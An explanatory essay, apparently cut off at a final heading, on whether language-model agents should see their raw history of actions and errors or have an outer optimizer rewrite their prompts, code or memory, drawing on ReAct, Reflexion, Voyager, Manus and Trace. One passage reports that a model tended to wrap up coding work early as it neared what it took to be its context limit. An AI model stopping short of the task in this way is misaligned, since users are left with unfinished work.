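# Should an AI agent see its own history, or should an outer optimizer decide what it sees?

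## What an agent's history is and who decides what it sees

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The action may be a web search, a command typed into a computer or a call to an airline's booking service. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the program has to supply any information it needs about earlier steps as text each time. The agent's designer therefore has to choose that text.

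Designers have taken two approaches. In the first, the model reads its own past actions and errors and decides how to respond. The best-known examples are ReAct, a 2022 prompting method, and Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft. In the second, an outer optimizer, which is a separate process and usually another language-model call, reads the record and rewrites the agent's prompt, code or memory. The agent then sees only as much of its past as the optimizer has included there. The 2024 programming framework Trace is an influential early example. Many working systems combine the two approaches. The choice matters because the record of a failed attempt may help or mislead the next one, and because whoever writes the record influences everything the agent does afterwards.

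### The agent loop

Engineers call the ordinary software around the model a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all for coding agents, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, where the system stores its state, how results come back and how the system recovers from failures.

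Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context (all the text the model reads before its next output) from standing instructions, tool descriptions, a few facts about the machine, and the user's request. The model then writes either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the context, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer.

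In symbols:

C(t+1) = C(t) + (action, result)

Here C(t) is the context at step t, and the plus sign means appending text. The accumulated text is the agent's history, the ordered record of its thoughts, actions, results and errors. An unedited history is a raw trace. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in terms of probability, with the agent drawing its next action from a distribution conditioned on the goal and the whole trace so far. Editing the trace can therefore change the probability of every later action.

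Language models don't require an agent's history to be built by appending. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PreAct* that the environment determines what comes back after an action, so the agent's designer can work only on the policy that picks actions and the way the history is put together. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) replaces appending with a general update function. In a well-designed system, this function summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes, and appending is the special case where it does none of these.

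How far an agent can get by only appending to its history is disputed. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four conditions for being a harness, one of which is actively managing what enters and leaves the model's context. A program that just puts its whole history into the context fails this test, and Macedo calls it brittle on long tasks. But Barbaste and colleagues' collection includes mini-SWE-agent, a research system of about 100 lines whose message list grows without limit. Its results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the models and dates differ. On a strict reading of Macedo's test, mini-SWE-agent isn't a harness, but its results seem to show that an agent needs little editing of its history on tasks short enough to fit in the context.

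Appending to the history can also be cheaper than editing it. Suppose the opening prompt has p tokens (the word fragments that models read) and each step adds k more. Over n calls the model reads np + kn(n−1)/2 tokens, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. With a 5,000-token prompt, 1,000 tokens per step and 100 calls, that is about 5.5 million tokens. Providers can reuse the computation for text the model has already processed, but only for the part at the start of the new prompt that exactly matches the old one. Codex is designed to keep that part unchanged, and Bolin reports that the cost of sampling then grows linearly. If the user changes the working directory halfway through, Codex adds a message about the change and leaves the outdated one in place. Correcting an early line would mean processing everything after it again. A designer may therefore keep a full history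 to save money, whether or not it helps the model reason.

An agent can't keep appending to its history indefinitely, because every model has a maximum context length. In seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, a model call replaces most of the history with a summary once it passes a set size, a step called compaction. On a long enough task, an agent that started with its full history ends up with an edited one.

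### Two time scales, and two questions about the past

So far, an agent's history has meant the earlier steps of the same task. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) distinguish this agent loop from a "learning loop", which accumulates experience across tasks. In the learning loop, one failed attempt matters less than eventual mastery. Outer optimizers mostly work in this second loop. They read the histories of finished runs and edit an artifact, such as a prompt, a program or a set of notes, that the agent uses in its next run.

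Automated learning loops have spread slowly. Nie and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design, even simple prompt tuning. But commercial products now include them. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a "dream" as a separate job that reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced. The job typically takes minutes to a few hours. Codex has a background process that turns earlier conversations into local memory files. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it skips sessions that are still active, so an agent in the middle of a failing task gets no help from it until later.

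On either time scale, who reads the past and who decides what to keep of it are separate questions. With mini-SWE-agent, the model reads everything and nobody selects. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a server that removes material from the conversation before the prompt reaches the model, while the customer's application keeps the full record, so a person can read things that the model can't.

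Du suggests that who decides what an agent sees may be the most consequential dimension of memory design and the least discussed. The decision can rest with a fixed rule, the working model using memory tools, or a policy trained for the purpose. Barbaste and colleagues found other arrangements for memory that lasts between sessions. In Codex, a sandboxed sub-agent consolidates memories on its own. Google's Gemini CLI has a sub-agent that searches finished sessions for reusable skills, but its proposals stay in an inbox until the user approves them. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, instructs the working model itself to write durable facts to a file.

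Handing the history to an optimizer doesn't remove the selection problem either, because the optimizer is usually a language model too, and someone has to decide what goes into its context. Nie and colleagues call the number of steps the optimizer sees from each run the credit horizon, and they treat the number of runs per update as another choice for the engineer.

### One failed booking under four designs

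Take an invented case. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 5 March 2027. The agent searches, picks a flight and calls the booking service with the date 05/03/2027. The service accepts only the form YYYY-MM-DD, and it returns an error that states as much. The failed call and its error message together make up the failure record. What the model reads before the next attempt depends on the design:

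| Design | What the next context contains | Wrong date in view? | Right format in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | The request, the search and its results, the failed call, the error message | Yes | Yes |
| History edited during the task | The request, the chosen flight, and whatever a rule or summary kept of the failure | Depends on the edit | Depends on the edit |
| Artifact rewritten by an outer optimizer | The request and revised instructions or tools | No | Yes, if the optimizer drew that lesson and wrote it as an instruction |
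| Clean restart | The request and the original instructions | No | No |

With the full history, the model has the remedy in its input and may well book the flight on its next call. Duan and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which an agent on Delta's website selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognized the problem at the next step, and three steps later it had reopened the Delta site to resume the search, without outside help.

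When something edits the history during the task, whether an error survives depends largely on how recent it is. Gemini CLI compacts the history once it exceeds half of the model's limit and keeps the most recent 30% word for word. A recent date error would stay intact, but a much earlier one would survive only if the summary included it. Fixed rules carry a different risk. Anthropic offers one that clears old tool results. Depending on its settings, such a rule could remove the error message but leave the failed call, so the model would read the wrong date with nothing to mark it as wrong.

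The outer optimizer typically acts after the run. It might read this trace alongside twenty others in which the same call failed, and add a line about dates to the tool's description. Or it might write a small function that converts any date before the call goes out, so the model doesn't have to produce the right format. The user who wanted a seat to Oslo benefits only if the harness runs the task again afterwards. A lesson can also be true but too broad. To illustrate how memories condense, Du imagines an agent that turns three corrections from a user into the note "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". That note could be accurate about the user and still lead an agent to make this same failed booking.

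A clean restart removes the failed attempt from the context, and the agent tries again from the original request. If each fresh attempt has probability q of using the right format, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is 67% for q = 0.2 and five attempts. If the harness always takes the model's single most probable output, the attempts aren't independent, because the same context should produce the same wrong call each time. A restart also doesn't undo anything the failed attempt changed outside the context. If the service had put a hold on the seat before rejecting the date, the restarted agent would have no record of the hold.

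Working systems tend to carry some information from one context to the next. An engineer at Anthropic, writing about coding runs that last for hours, describes "context resets" in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a written handoff from the old one. These resets were essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets and used compaction to manage the growing history. This is one team's experience, but it is a reason to be careful about drawing general conclusions from tests of a single model.

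### Reliability and control

Comparing the designs requires two standards. One is reliability, which means that an agent finishes its tasks and does not repeat its errors. An agent may do one without the other, for example by correcting a date but still booking the wrong flight. Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs and found that agents corrected 725 of them without help, though correcting an error does not mean completing the task. Agents corrected 55% of errors on desktop and browser tasks from one benchmark and 33% on web tasks from another, but the agents differed, and the web recordings lacked screenshots that might have shown more corrections.

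Repeated errors are hard to count. Under Duan and colleagues' rules, several failed tries before a recovery make up one error, while a relapse after the recovery is a new one. An agent that sent the wrong date five times and then got it right would score one recovered error, though the user would have paid for five useless calls. Fu and colleagues show a ReAct agent doing something similar in a database task, where it kept using a wrong column name. Errors can also recur across tasks. If every booking starts from an empty history, an agent that always recovers may still send the wrong date first each time.

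Control means that people can predict, inspect and reverse what shapes the agent's behaviour. The booking agent's operator would know before a run what kind of text the model will read, and could find the line behind a bad booking afterwards and remove it. Current products support inspection and reversal better than prediction. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories stored as files, with a log that traces each one to an agent and a session, and a way to roll back to earlier versions. Dreams never alter their input, so a user can discard the result, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can either let updates happen automatically or review changes first. But according to the documentation, an instruction to change one particular sentence generally has no effect on a dream, which makes the result harder to predict.

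Codex's compaction has become harder to inspect. An early version produced an ordinary written summary, which anyone could check for the date format. According to Bolin, the newer version returns an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation but that the user can't read.

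## The case for showing the agent its full history

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) argues against hiding errors from the model. Ji works on Manus, a commercial agent that operates a browser and a command line. Engineers who build agents are often tempted to hide errors, usually by cleaning up the trace, retrying the action, or resetting the model's state and hoping for a better random draw. Ji writes, "Erasing failure removes evidence." An error message is the environment's response to a particular action, and a model that can't see it can't tell that the action failed, so it can't adapt.

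The claim has a precise version. Let π(a | c) be the probability that the model chooses action a after reading context c. Suppose it chooses a and gets the error e. Then Ji's claim is that

π(a | c, a, e) < π(a | c)

A model that can see a failed action and its error is less likely to choose that action again. In the flight example, a model that has read the rejection should be less likely to send 05/03/2027 a second time. It also has to choose a better action, which is easy there because the error message states the right format. Both ReAct and Voyager rely on this idea. Voyager includes a test that removes only the execution errors, but ReAct's experiments don't isolate the effect of visible errors.

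### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from an agent that appends every action and its result, called an observation, to its context. It then adds a new kind of action, a thought, which is a passage of free-form reasoning. A thought changes nothing in the environment and produces no observation. It is only added to the context, where the model can use it at later steps to track a plan or respond to an error. Most of the experiments involved no training. Google's PaLM-540B continued in the format of a few worked examples in its prompt.

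One of those worked examples comes from a fact-checking task. The claim is that "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003, and the agent can search Wikipedia:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the song and check its chart position | Search "Beautiful" | No such page, and five similar titles |
| 2 | One of the suggestions is the Christina Aguilera song | Search for that title | The start of the article, with no chart position |
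| 3 | The text doesn't mention Billboard | Look up "Billboard Hot 100" in the article | The song peaked at number two |
| 4 | The year is missing | Answer "not enough info" | |

The failed search stays in the context, along with the observation that shows how to fix it. But a person wrote this trace, so it illustrates the format and isn't evidence that models recover this way.

The evidence comes from two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a household text game with tasks such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with "Act", which used the same examples with the thoughts removed. On 134 games, ReAct succeeded in 71% with the best of six prompts and 57% on average, while Act's best was 45%. An earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert runs per task type reached 37%. In WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that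 met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 cases, compared with 30.1% for Act and 59.6% for human experts.

Act saw its history too, so the comparison measures the value of thoughts. It doesn't test the value of showing an agent its history, though these results are often taken as support for doing so.

One of Act's runs is a counterexample to the simple version of the claim. In an ALFWorld game, Act picked up a knife and tried to clean it in the sink without first walking to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens." Act then moved around the countertops and went back to the same command. It tried the command four times in all, with every earlier failure in its context. In the same game, ReAct wrote after picking up the knife that it next had to go to the sink, and it completed the task. "Nothing happens" is much less informative than a list of five similar titles, though, and a later section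 covers how the form of an error affects recovery.

Reasoning about the feedback seems to have mattered more than repeating it. Yao and colleagues tested a variant whose thoughts covered only the state of the environment and the current subgoal, and its best result on ALFWorld was 53%. ReAct itself also got stuck in loops. In a sample of its failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, they classed 47% as reasoning errors, a category that includes getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. They suspected that the loops came from greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next token.

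*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that thoughts explain the ALFWorld gains. It attributes the gains to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, affected the results. If that is right, the ALFWorld scores are not evidence that either thoughts or visible history help. The objection applies less to current coding agents such as Codex, whose context opens with instructions and tool descriptions rather than worked examples.

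Fu and colleagues come closer to varying the history itself. Their agent, PreAct, predicts what it will observe after each action, and they changed how many of its past predictions stayed in the context. With GPT-4, success on household tasks was 66% with no predictions, 70% with only the latest one and 74% with all of them. On operating-system tasks the figures were 40.9%, 42.3% and 43.1%, and on database tasks 50%, 51% and 51.3%. On lateral-thinking puzzles, a longer history made the model refuse to answer more often, and performance fell. Apart from the puzzles, these results mildly support keeping more history. But the agent could see its actions and errors in every condition, so the experiment didn't test hiding them.

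ReAct makes the agent easier to control because its thoughts are ordinary text. A person can read them during a run, and Yao and colleagues show that editing a thought can redirect the agent.

### Reflexion and the written critique

A ReAct agent's history ends when its attempt ends. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent further attempts, with a written critique of the earlier ones. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator, which may be a model or a simple rule, scores the run. If the score is bad, a self-reflection model reads the run, the score and any earlier critiques, and writes a new critique. The harness then resets the environment, and the actor starts again with the critique in its context. The agent usually keeps one to three critiques. In household tasks, these replace the raw record of the failed attempt. In coding tasks, the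 actor also sees its previous code and the test results.

Shinn and colleagues give an example in which the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt, the agent found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also was. It then went to desk 2 and tried twice to use the lamp from there, without success. In its critique, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The second attempt took three actions: go to desk 1, take the mug, turn on the lamp. The advice about order was wrong, or at least unnecessary, since the agent took the mug first again and succeeded. The lamp's location was the useful part of the critique, and it was already in the raw trace.

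On ALFWorld, the agent with critiques solved 130 of 134 games within 12 trials. It was compared with a plain ReAct agent that restarted each failed game from the beginning with no critique. That agent stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On HotpotQA, restarts without critiques solved none of the questions the agent had failed the first time, even though the sampling was random enough to produce different attempts. The chance of success on each of those questions must have been close to zero, so more attempts would hardly help.

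Two smaller experiments separate the raw record from the critique. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues gave the model its most recent attempt to read, and then added a critique. The critique was worth another 8 percentage points. They also ran GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust:

| What the model had when revising its code | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No revision (baseline) | 60% |
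| Failed tests, no critique | 60% |
| Critique, no tests | 52% |
| Failed tests and a critique | 68% |

This is probably the best early support for the claim that errors are evidence. Without test results, the model couldn't tell whether its code already worked, and its revisions made the results worse. But test failures alone didn't help, at least for the GPT-4 of early 2023, which could use them only with a written explanation. The sample is small, so each 8-point gap is only four problems.

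Critiques also depend on the evaluator. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below plain GPT-4's 80.1%. The agent wrote its own tests, and about 16% of the solutions that passed them were wrong, so it submitted faulty code without seeing an error. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its critiques weren't helpful.

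### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built an agent that explores Minecraft by writing programs. Its standing goal is to discover as many different things as possible. One cycle goes as follows:

1. **Curriculum.** A GPT-4 call proposes the next task, such as crafting a stone shovel. It reads the agent's inventory and surroundings, along with lists of the tasks that the agent has completed and failed.
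2. **Writing code.** Another GPT-4 call writes a program for the task. Its prompt contains guidelines, basic functions for moving and crafting, relevant programs from earlier tasks, and the agent's current state. After the first round it also contains the last round's code, the feedback from the game, any execution errors and a critique. The model has to explain why the previous code failed before it writes a new version.
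3. **Verification.** After the program has run, a separate GPT-4 call reads the task and the agent's state, but not the code, and decides whether the agent succeeded. If not, it writes the critique for the next round.
4. **Repair or abandon.** The code-writing model gets at most four rounds. After that the agent moves on to another task.
5. **Skill library.** If the verifier accepts the result, the harness saves the program with a short description. For later tasks, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best.

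Game feedback reports progress within the world, such as that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks, while execution errors come from the program interpreter. In one case, GPT-4 wrote code to craft an "acacia axe", and the interpreter returned an error because Minecraft has no such item. On the next round, the model crafted a wooden axe instead, which is the sort of recovery Ji has in mind.

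Wang and colleagues' pseudocode shows exactly how far this evidence travels:

| Item | Visible in the next round of the same task? | Kept for later tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | Only if the verifier accepted the result |
| Game feedback | Yes | No |
| Execution error | Yes | No |
| Critique | Yes | No |
| Name of the task | Yes | Yes, in the curriculum's list of completed or failed tasks |

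The harness clears the code, feedback, errors and critique at the start of each task, so if the curriculum proposes a failed task again, the code-writing model has no record of what went wrong. The library can store the wooden axe program but not the error that led to it.

Voyager is therefore a mixed design that shows the model its errors within a task and filters them out between tasks. Even within a task, the model doesn't see its full history. To save tokens, Voyager starts each model call with a fresh prompt rather than continuing a conversation, and each round's record overwrites the last. In the third round, the model sees the error from the second but not from the first. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) places both Voyager and Reflexion among systems that reuse experience while leaving a language model to decide each step.

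Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Voyager to see how many different items it still found. The largest effects came from parts other than the error record:

- With a random curriculum, the agent found 93% fewer items, because it attempted some tasks long before it was ready for them.
- Without self-verification it found 73% fewer. This was the most important of the three kinds of feedback.
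- Without the skill library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages.
- GPT-4 obtained 5.7 times as many items as GPT-3.5 did when writing the code.

They also removed the game feedback and the execution errors, one at a time. The full system outperformed both reduced versions, which supports showing the agent its errors, but they give no percentage for either version in the text.

The comparisons with other agents don't fill the gap. Voyager found 63 items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the alternatives, and took an average of 6 rounds to make its first wooden tool. A ReAct agent never made one in three runs, but Wang and colleagues hadn't given it the execution errors. Their Reflexion agent received both the errors and Voyager's verifier, and it never made a wooden tool either. AutoGPT, an agent that splits goals into subgoals, also received the errors and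 took 92 rounds on average. For a goal as open as exploring Minecraft, seeing errors appears to help little unless something also picks tasks of the right difficulty.

The filtered memory did help. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT had no successes on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 runs with Voyager's library. So part of Voyager, a system people cite in favor of letting agents see their errors, supports keeping only what worked.

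### The Manus advice

By 2025, engineers had far more experience with long runs. Ji reports that a typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls and that errors are normal in tasks with many steps. Ji advises leaving the failed action in the context, along with the resulting observation or stack trace (the interpreter's report of where a program failed). Ji calls this one of the most effective ways to improve an agent's behaviour, and adds that academic benchmarks mostly leave out error recovery because they measure success under ideal conditions.

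This advice rests on engineering experience. Ji publishes no comparison between runs with and without the errors, and writes that "None of what we've shared here is universal truth". The experience is still worth something, since Manus has had millions of users. But the team rebuilt its framework four times, and a rebuild usually changes many things at once, so outsiders can't easily tell how much this choice contributed.

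But Ji also warns in the same article that language models are excellent mimics, and that a context full of similar actions leads to more of the same. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats actions that no longer fit. The team counters this by slightly varying the wording and format. Ji doesn't apply this warning to errors, but it probably applies to them too. A failed action in the context is evidence against that action, which lowers π(a | c, a, e), but it is also an example of the action, which raises that probability. A single failure with a clear error message should mostly act as evidence, while a run of identical failures, like the four attempts to clean the knife, may act more as a pattern to continue. Researchers have since run controlled tests of retained errors, which a later section covers.

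Manus doesn't keep its full history in the context either. It may drop the text of a web page if it keeps the address, or the contents of a document if it keeps the file path, so that the agent can fetch the material again. Ji argues that any irreversible compression is risky, because an agent chooses each action based on everything before it, and nobody can reliably predict which observation will turn out to be critical ten steps later. On this view, the agent must be able to retrieve the evidence but doesn't always need it in context. This is a weaker position than "show everything", and I think a more defensible one.

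### What it costs to edit a history

Ji also argues that editing an agent's history makes it more expensive to run. An edit to early text forces the model to process everything after it again, because the provider's stored computation (the KV cache) only covers the unchanged start of the prompt. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard price. Ji reports that Claude Sonnet in 2025 cost $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $3 per million uncached ones. Manus reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes, so input prices have a large effect on its costs.

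In the earlier example of 100 calls, with a 5,000-token prompt and 1,000 new tokens per step, the model reads 5.5 million tokens, which would cost about $16 at Ji's uncached price. If the harness only appends to the context, 104,000 of those tokens are new and the rest come from the cache, so the run costs about $2, excluding the model's output and any charge for storing the cache.

Now suppose that the harness deletes a failed first step from the model's history just before call 50. About 47,000 tokens that would have come from the cache then cost the full price, which adds about 13 cents. Each remaining call has 1,000 fewer tokens, which saves about 1.5 cents in total. An ordinary call at that point costs about 2 cents, so the deletion pays for itself only if it reduces the number of calls the agent needs by roughly six.

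The caching argument depends heavily on timing, though. If the harness deletes a failed step right away, nothing comes after it in the context and the earlier text still matches the cache, so the deletion requires almost no recomputation. Caching is therefore a reason not to remove old errors, but it has little bearing on whether to remove a new one.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that caching cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80% across three major providers, although caching the entire context indiscriminately could increase delays. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes a test of history editing in which GPT-OSS-120B attempted 100 tasks four times each. Keeping only the latest 12 rounds of tool results cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything, presumably because a moving window keeps changing the early text. Summarizing the history once it reached 48,000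 tokens saved about 7% but lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Engineers can get around some of this. The method in *CADOC* (2026) marks text as replaceable but replaces it later, so that one rebuild of the cache covers several edits. *Cache Engineering for Agents* deletes old tool results directly from the cache without recomputing what follows, which lowered cost and raised accuracy compared with keeping the full history. This requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of a commercial model generally don't have. But the gain in accuracy suggests that at least some of the old material was hurting the model's performance, and that a full history is sometimes not the best option even when it is the cheapest.

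### The same loop in current agents

The results from 2022 and 2023 are dated because PaLM-540B, GPT-3 and the first GPT-4 were much weaker than current models. Their success rates are little guide to how well an agent recovers from errors today. Current models may not need their test failures explained to them, as some models did in 2023.

Coding agents still use the ReAct loop. Barbaste and colleagues found some variation of it in all eleven of the coding agents they examined, and nine use the plain cycle of action and observation. Aider, an open-source coding agent, adds a reflection step. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports a lower share, with 7 of 13 open-source coding agents using a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure. The two studies chose different agents, and the first used a looser test because it counted any variation of ReAct. The exceptions in the second study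 include Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps with no feedback loop, and Moatless Tools, which searches through a tree of possible attempts.

Reflexion is still used as an add-on. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a ReAct actor with a memory of at most three reflections. An evaluator scores the history after every action, so the agent can get a critique before the attempt ends.

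The main change since the 2022 agents is that models now usually request an action through a structured function call instead of writing out a line of text such as Search[Beautiful]. The harness still appends the result, including any error, and calls the model again. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request even though OpenAI's servers could store it. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, one reason is to support customers who don't allow OpenAI to retain their data.

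García-Carrasco and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant every week to move the wake-up alarm half an hour later and turn off the others, because the next day is a holiday. A basic agent keeps nothing from its earlier runs, so each week it looks up the available operations again, rereads their documentation and corrects any calls that fail.

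## The case for giving the history to an outer optimizer

An agent that corrects the same failed call every week is good at recovering, but it hasn't learned anything that lasts. The second tradition in agent design treats acting and learning as separate jobs and leaves the learning to the outer optimizer. Software companies already divide the work this way. When a program crashes, a developer reads the log, fixes the code and tests the fix, and the next user runs the new version without seeing the log.

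In symbols, a ReAct agent draws its next action from π(a | x, h), where x is what it currently observes and h is its history. With an outer optimizer O, the agent draws from π(a | x, θ), where θ is the artifact that O updates:

θ′ = O(θ, h)

The history still exists, but only the outer optimizer (O) reads it. In theory, this has clear advantages. O can compare many runs before it changes anything, whereas an agent in the middle of a booking sees only its own run. The operator can test a new artifact before any user depends on it. The agent's context also stays short, since a lesson that took fifty calls to learn may fit on one line.

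### Trace

*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) turned this idea into a general optimization problem, starting from the way engineers train neural networks. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error through the calculation to find how to change each weight, and the network itself doesn't read its past mistakes. Backpropagation requires derivatives, which don't exist for a system that mixes prompts, code and web searches. The paper replaces them with a record of the computation, which a language model reads to decide what to change.

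They call the problem Optimization with Trace Oracle, or OPTO. Each instance has three parts, (Θ, ω, T):

- **Parameters.** Θ is the set of values that the optimizer may choose from. A parameter θ can be a prompt, a number or the code of a function.
- **Context.** Here the word means a fixed text, ω, that tells the optimizer how to interpret feedback, such as "Minimize a loss function" or "Follow the feedback".
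- **Trace oracle.** T runs the system with the chosen θ and returns a pair, τ = (f, g). The feedback f may be a score, an error message or a sentence of advice about the output. The execution graph g records how the system produced that output.

The optimizer reads f and g in the light of ω, chooses a new θ, and the cycle repeats.

Each node in the execution graph is a value, and each arrow runs from one value to another that the program computed from it. A Python library, also called Trace, builds the graph while the program runs. The developer marks the values and functions to record and flags the ones the optimizer may change. If a function crashes, the graph ends there and the error message becomes the feedback.

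Much of what a program computes is irrelevant to a given parameter, so Trace passes the optimizer only the minimal subgraph, which contains the parameters, the output, every value on a path between them, and the direct inputs to those values. Cheng and colleagues use a puzzle to show why the optimizer needs this subgraph. The optimizer has to find a binary number with k digits. The program checks the digits in an arbitrary order and reports only which check failed, for example the third. The subgraph shows which digit the third check examined, so the optimizer can flip it. Without the subgraph, there are 2^k possible numbers to try, more than a million for k = 20.

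OptoPrime is the optimizer that Cheng and colleagues built for these problems. It writes out the subgraph as text that resembles a short program, with the intermediate values, the output and the feedback below. It then makes a single language-model call, which returns some reasoning and a suggested new value for each parameter. In one of their examples, the parameter is x = −1 and the program is:

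a = bar(x), y = a + 1, z = a × y

The text describes "bar" only as negative scaling, but it lists a = 2, y = 3 and z = 6, along with the feedback "Output should be larger." A model can infer that bar multiplies by −2, so lowering x raises z. For instance, x = −2 gives z = 4 × 5 = 20. OptoPrime can also store earlier parameter values and their feedback.

OptoPrime adopts any suggestion it can parse from the model's response, without checking that the new version is better. The idea that an agent should run on a tested artifact comes more from later systems than from OptoPrime.

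### Battleship

Cheng and colleagues' main illustration is the game of Battleship. In the version that Microsoft's *Adaptive Agent* describes, the opponent has hidden eight ships on a square board, and the player picks one square to hit each turn. The player here is a policy made of two Python functions. One, called "reason", analyses the board and proposes a plan, and the other, called "act", picks the square. Both start out empty except for a short description of the task and the board's symbols, which mark hits, misses and unknown squares. One cycle goes as follows:

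1. The policy receives the current board and returns a square.
2. The game updates the board and reports whether the shot hit a ship.
3. Trace sends OptoPrime this feedback, or the error message if the code crashed, together with the subgraph that links the two functions to the chosen square.
4. OptoPrime rewrites the functions, and the policy uses the new code for its next shot.

An early version of "reason" took the first unknown square, and an early "act" returned the same square every time. By the second iteration, both functions looked for the unknown square with the most unknown neighbours. By the eighth, they also gave extra weight to squares next to a hit, as a human player would. On new random boards, the policy levelled off at hitting about 60% of ship squares, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to chance in the game. OPRO, an earlier optimizer that receives past parameters and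 feedback but no execution graph, did worse after seven iterations than OptoPrime did after two.

The policy never reads a list of its earlier shots or the error messages from its crashes. These affect it only through the changes OptoPrime makes to its code. But the board shows every hit and miss so far, which gives the policy a nearly complete record of the current game. Most agents don't have such a record in front of them. An airline's booking service, for example, doesn't display the dates it has already rejected. Battleship is good evidence that an optimizer can write a strategy into code, but it doesn't test whether an agent can manage without its history when the current observation is incomplete. The finished policy also makes no model calls, so it is an ordinary program and not a language-model agent.

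### What the optimizer needs to read

Cheng and colleagues ran two larger experiments that took information away from the optimizer. In the first, OptoPrime set the green-light durations at a simulated four-way intersection by choosing two whole numbers between 15 and 90. Its feedback was an estimate of the delay to all vehicles. OptoPrime quickly became competitive with SCATS, an established traffic-control method, when it had its memory, but performed poorly without it. A single delay score doesn't show whether a green light is too long or too short, but comparing it with the scores of earlier settings can.

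In the second experiment, OptoPrime wrote Python code to control a simulated robot arm. The three tasks were to reach a point, push a puck to a goal, and pick up a puck and place it at a goal. Each run lasted at most ten steps, and the simulator commented on every step. After each run, OptoPrime received the whole run as a graph of about 30 operations and updated the code once. In one series of runs on the pick-and-place task, the tenth version closed the gripper on the puck but commanded it to open again on the way to the goal. The simulator's comments repeatedly suggested closing the gripper, and the thirteenth version kept it closed and completed the task.

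OptoPrime with its memory performed best overall. Removing the memory lowered its success rate, and hiding the execution trace made its results significantly worse and less stable. Even the full system's results varied a lot. Except on the reaching task, a series of runs usually ended with a controller that succeeded almost always or almost never. None of the language-model optimizers could solve the other two tasks until Cheng and colleagues added a sentence explaining the goal.

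So the history was still essential in these experiments, but to the optimizer rather than the agent. The results come from a version of GPT-4 released in early 2024, and they are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what optimizers can do.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EMHO*, ran a similar test with a recent model. Their optimizer edits the harness of an agent that navigates simulated rooms, and Qwen3.8-27B serves as both the agent and the optimizer. The original harness solved 60.0% of the basic navigation tasks. The optimized versions did better, depending on what the optimizer had read:

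| What the optimizer read | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Traces of past runs and the history of its own revisions | 76.7% |
| Revision history, no traces | 70.0% |
| Traces, no revision history | 66.7% |
| Only the current harness and its score | 63.3% |

The order agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results, since both kinds of record helped and they helped most together. The optimizer's record of its own failed edits seems to have helped at least as much as the record of the agent's failures. But the scores are consistent with a set of 30 tasks, and if that is the size, the highest and lowest scores in the table differ by four tasks. The optimizer had also practised on these same tasks. A later section covers how much of each trace an optimizer should read.

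### Editing prompts

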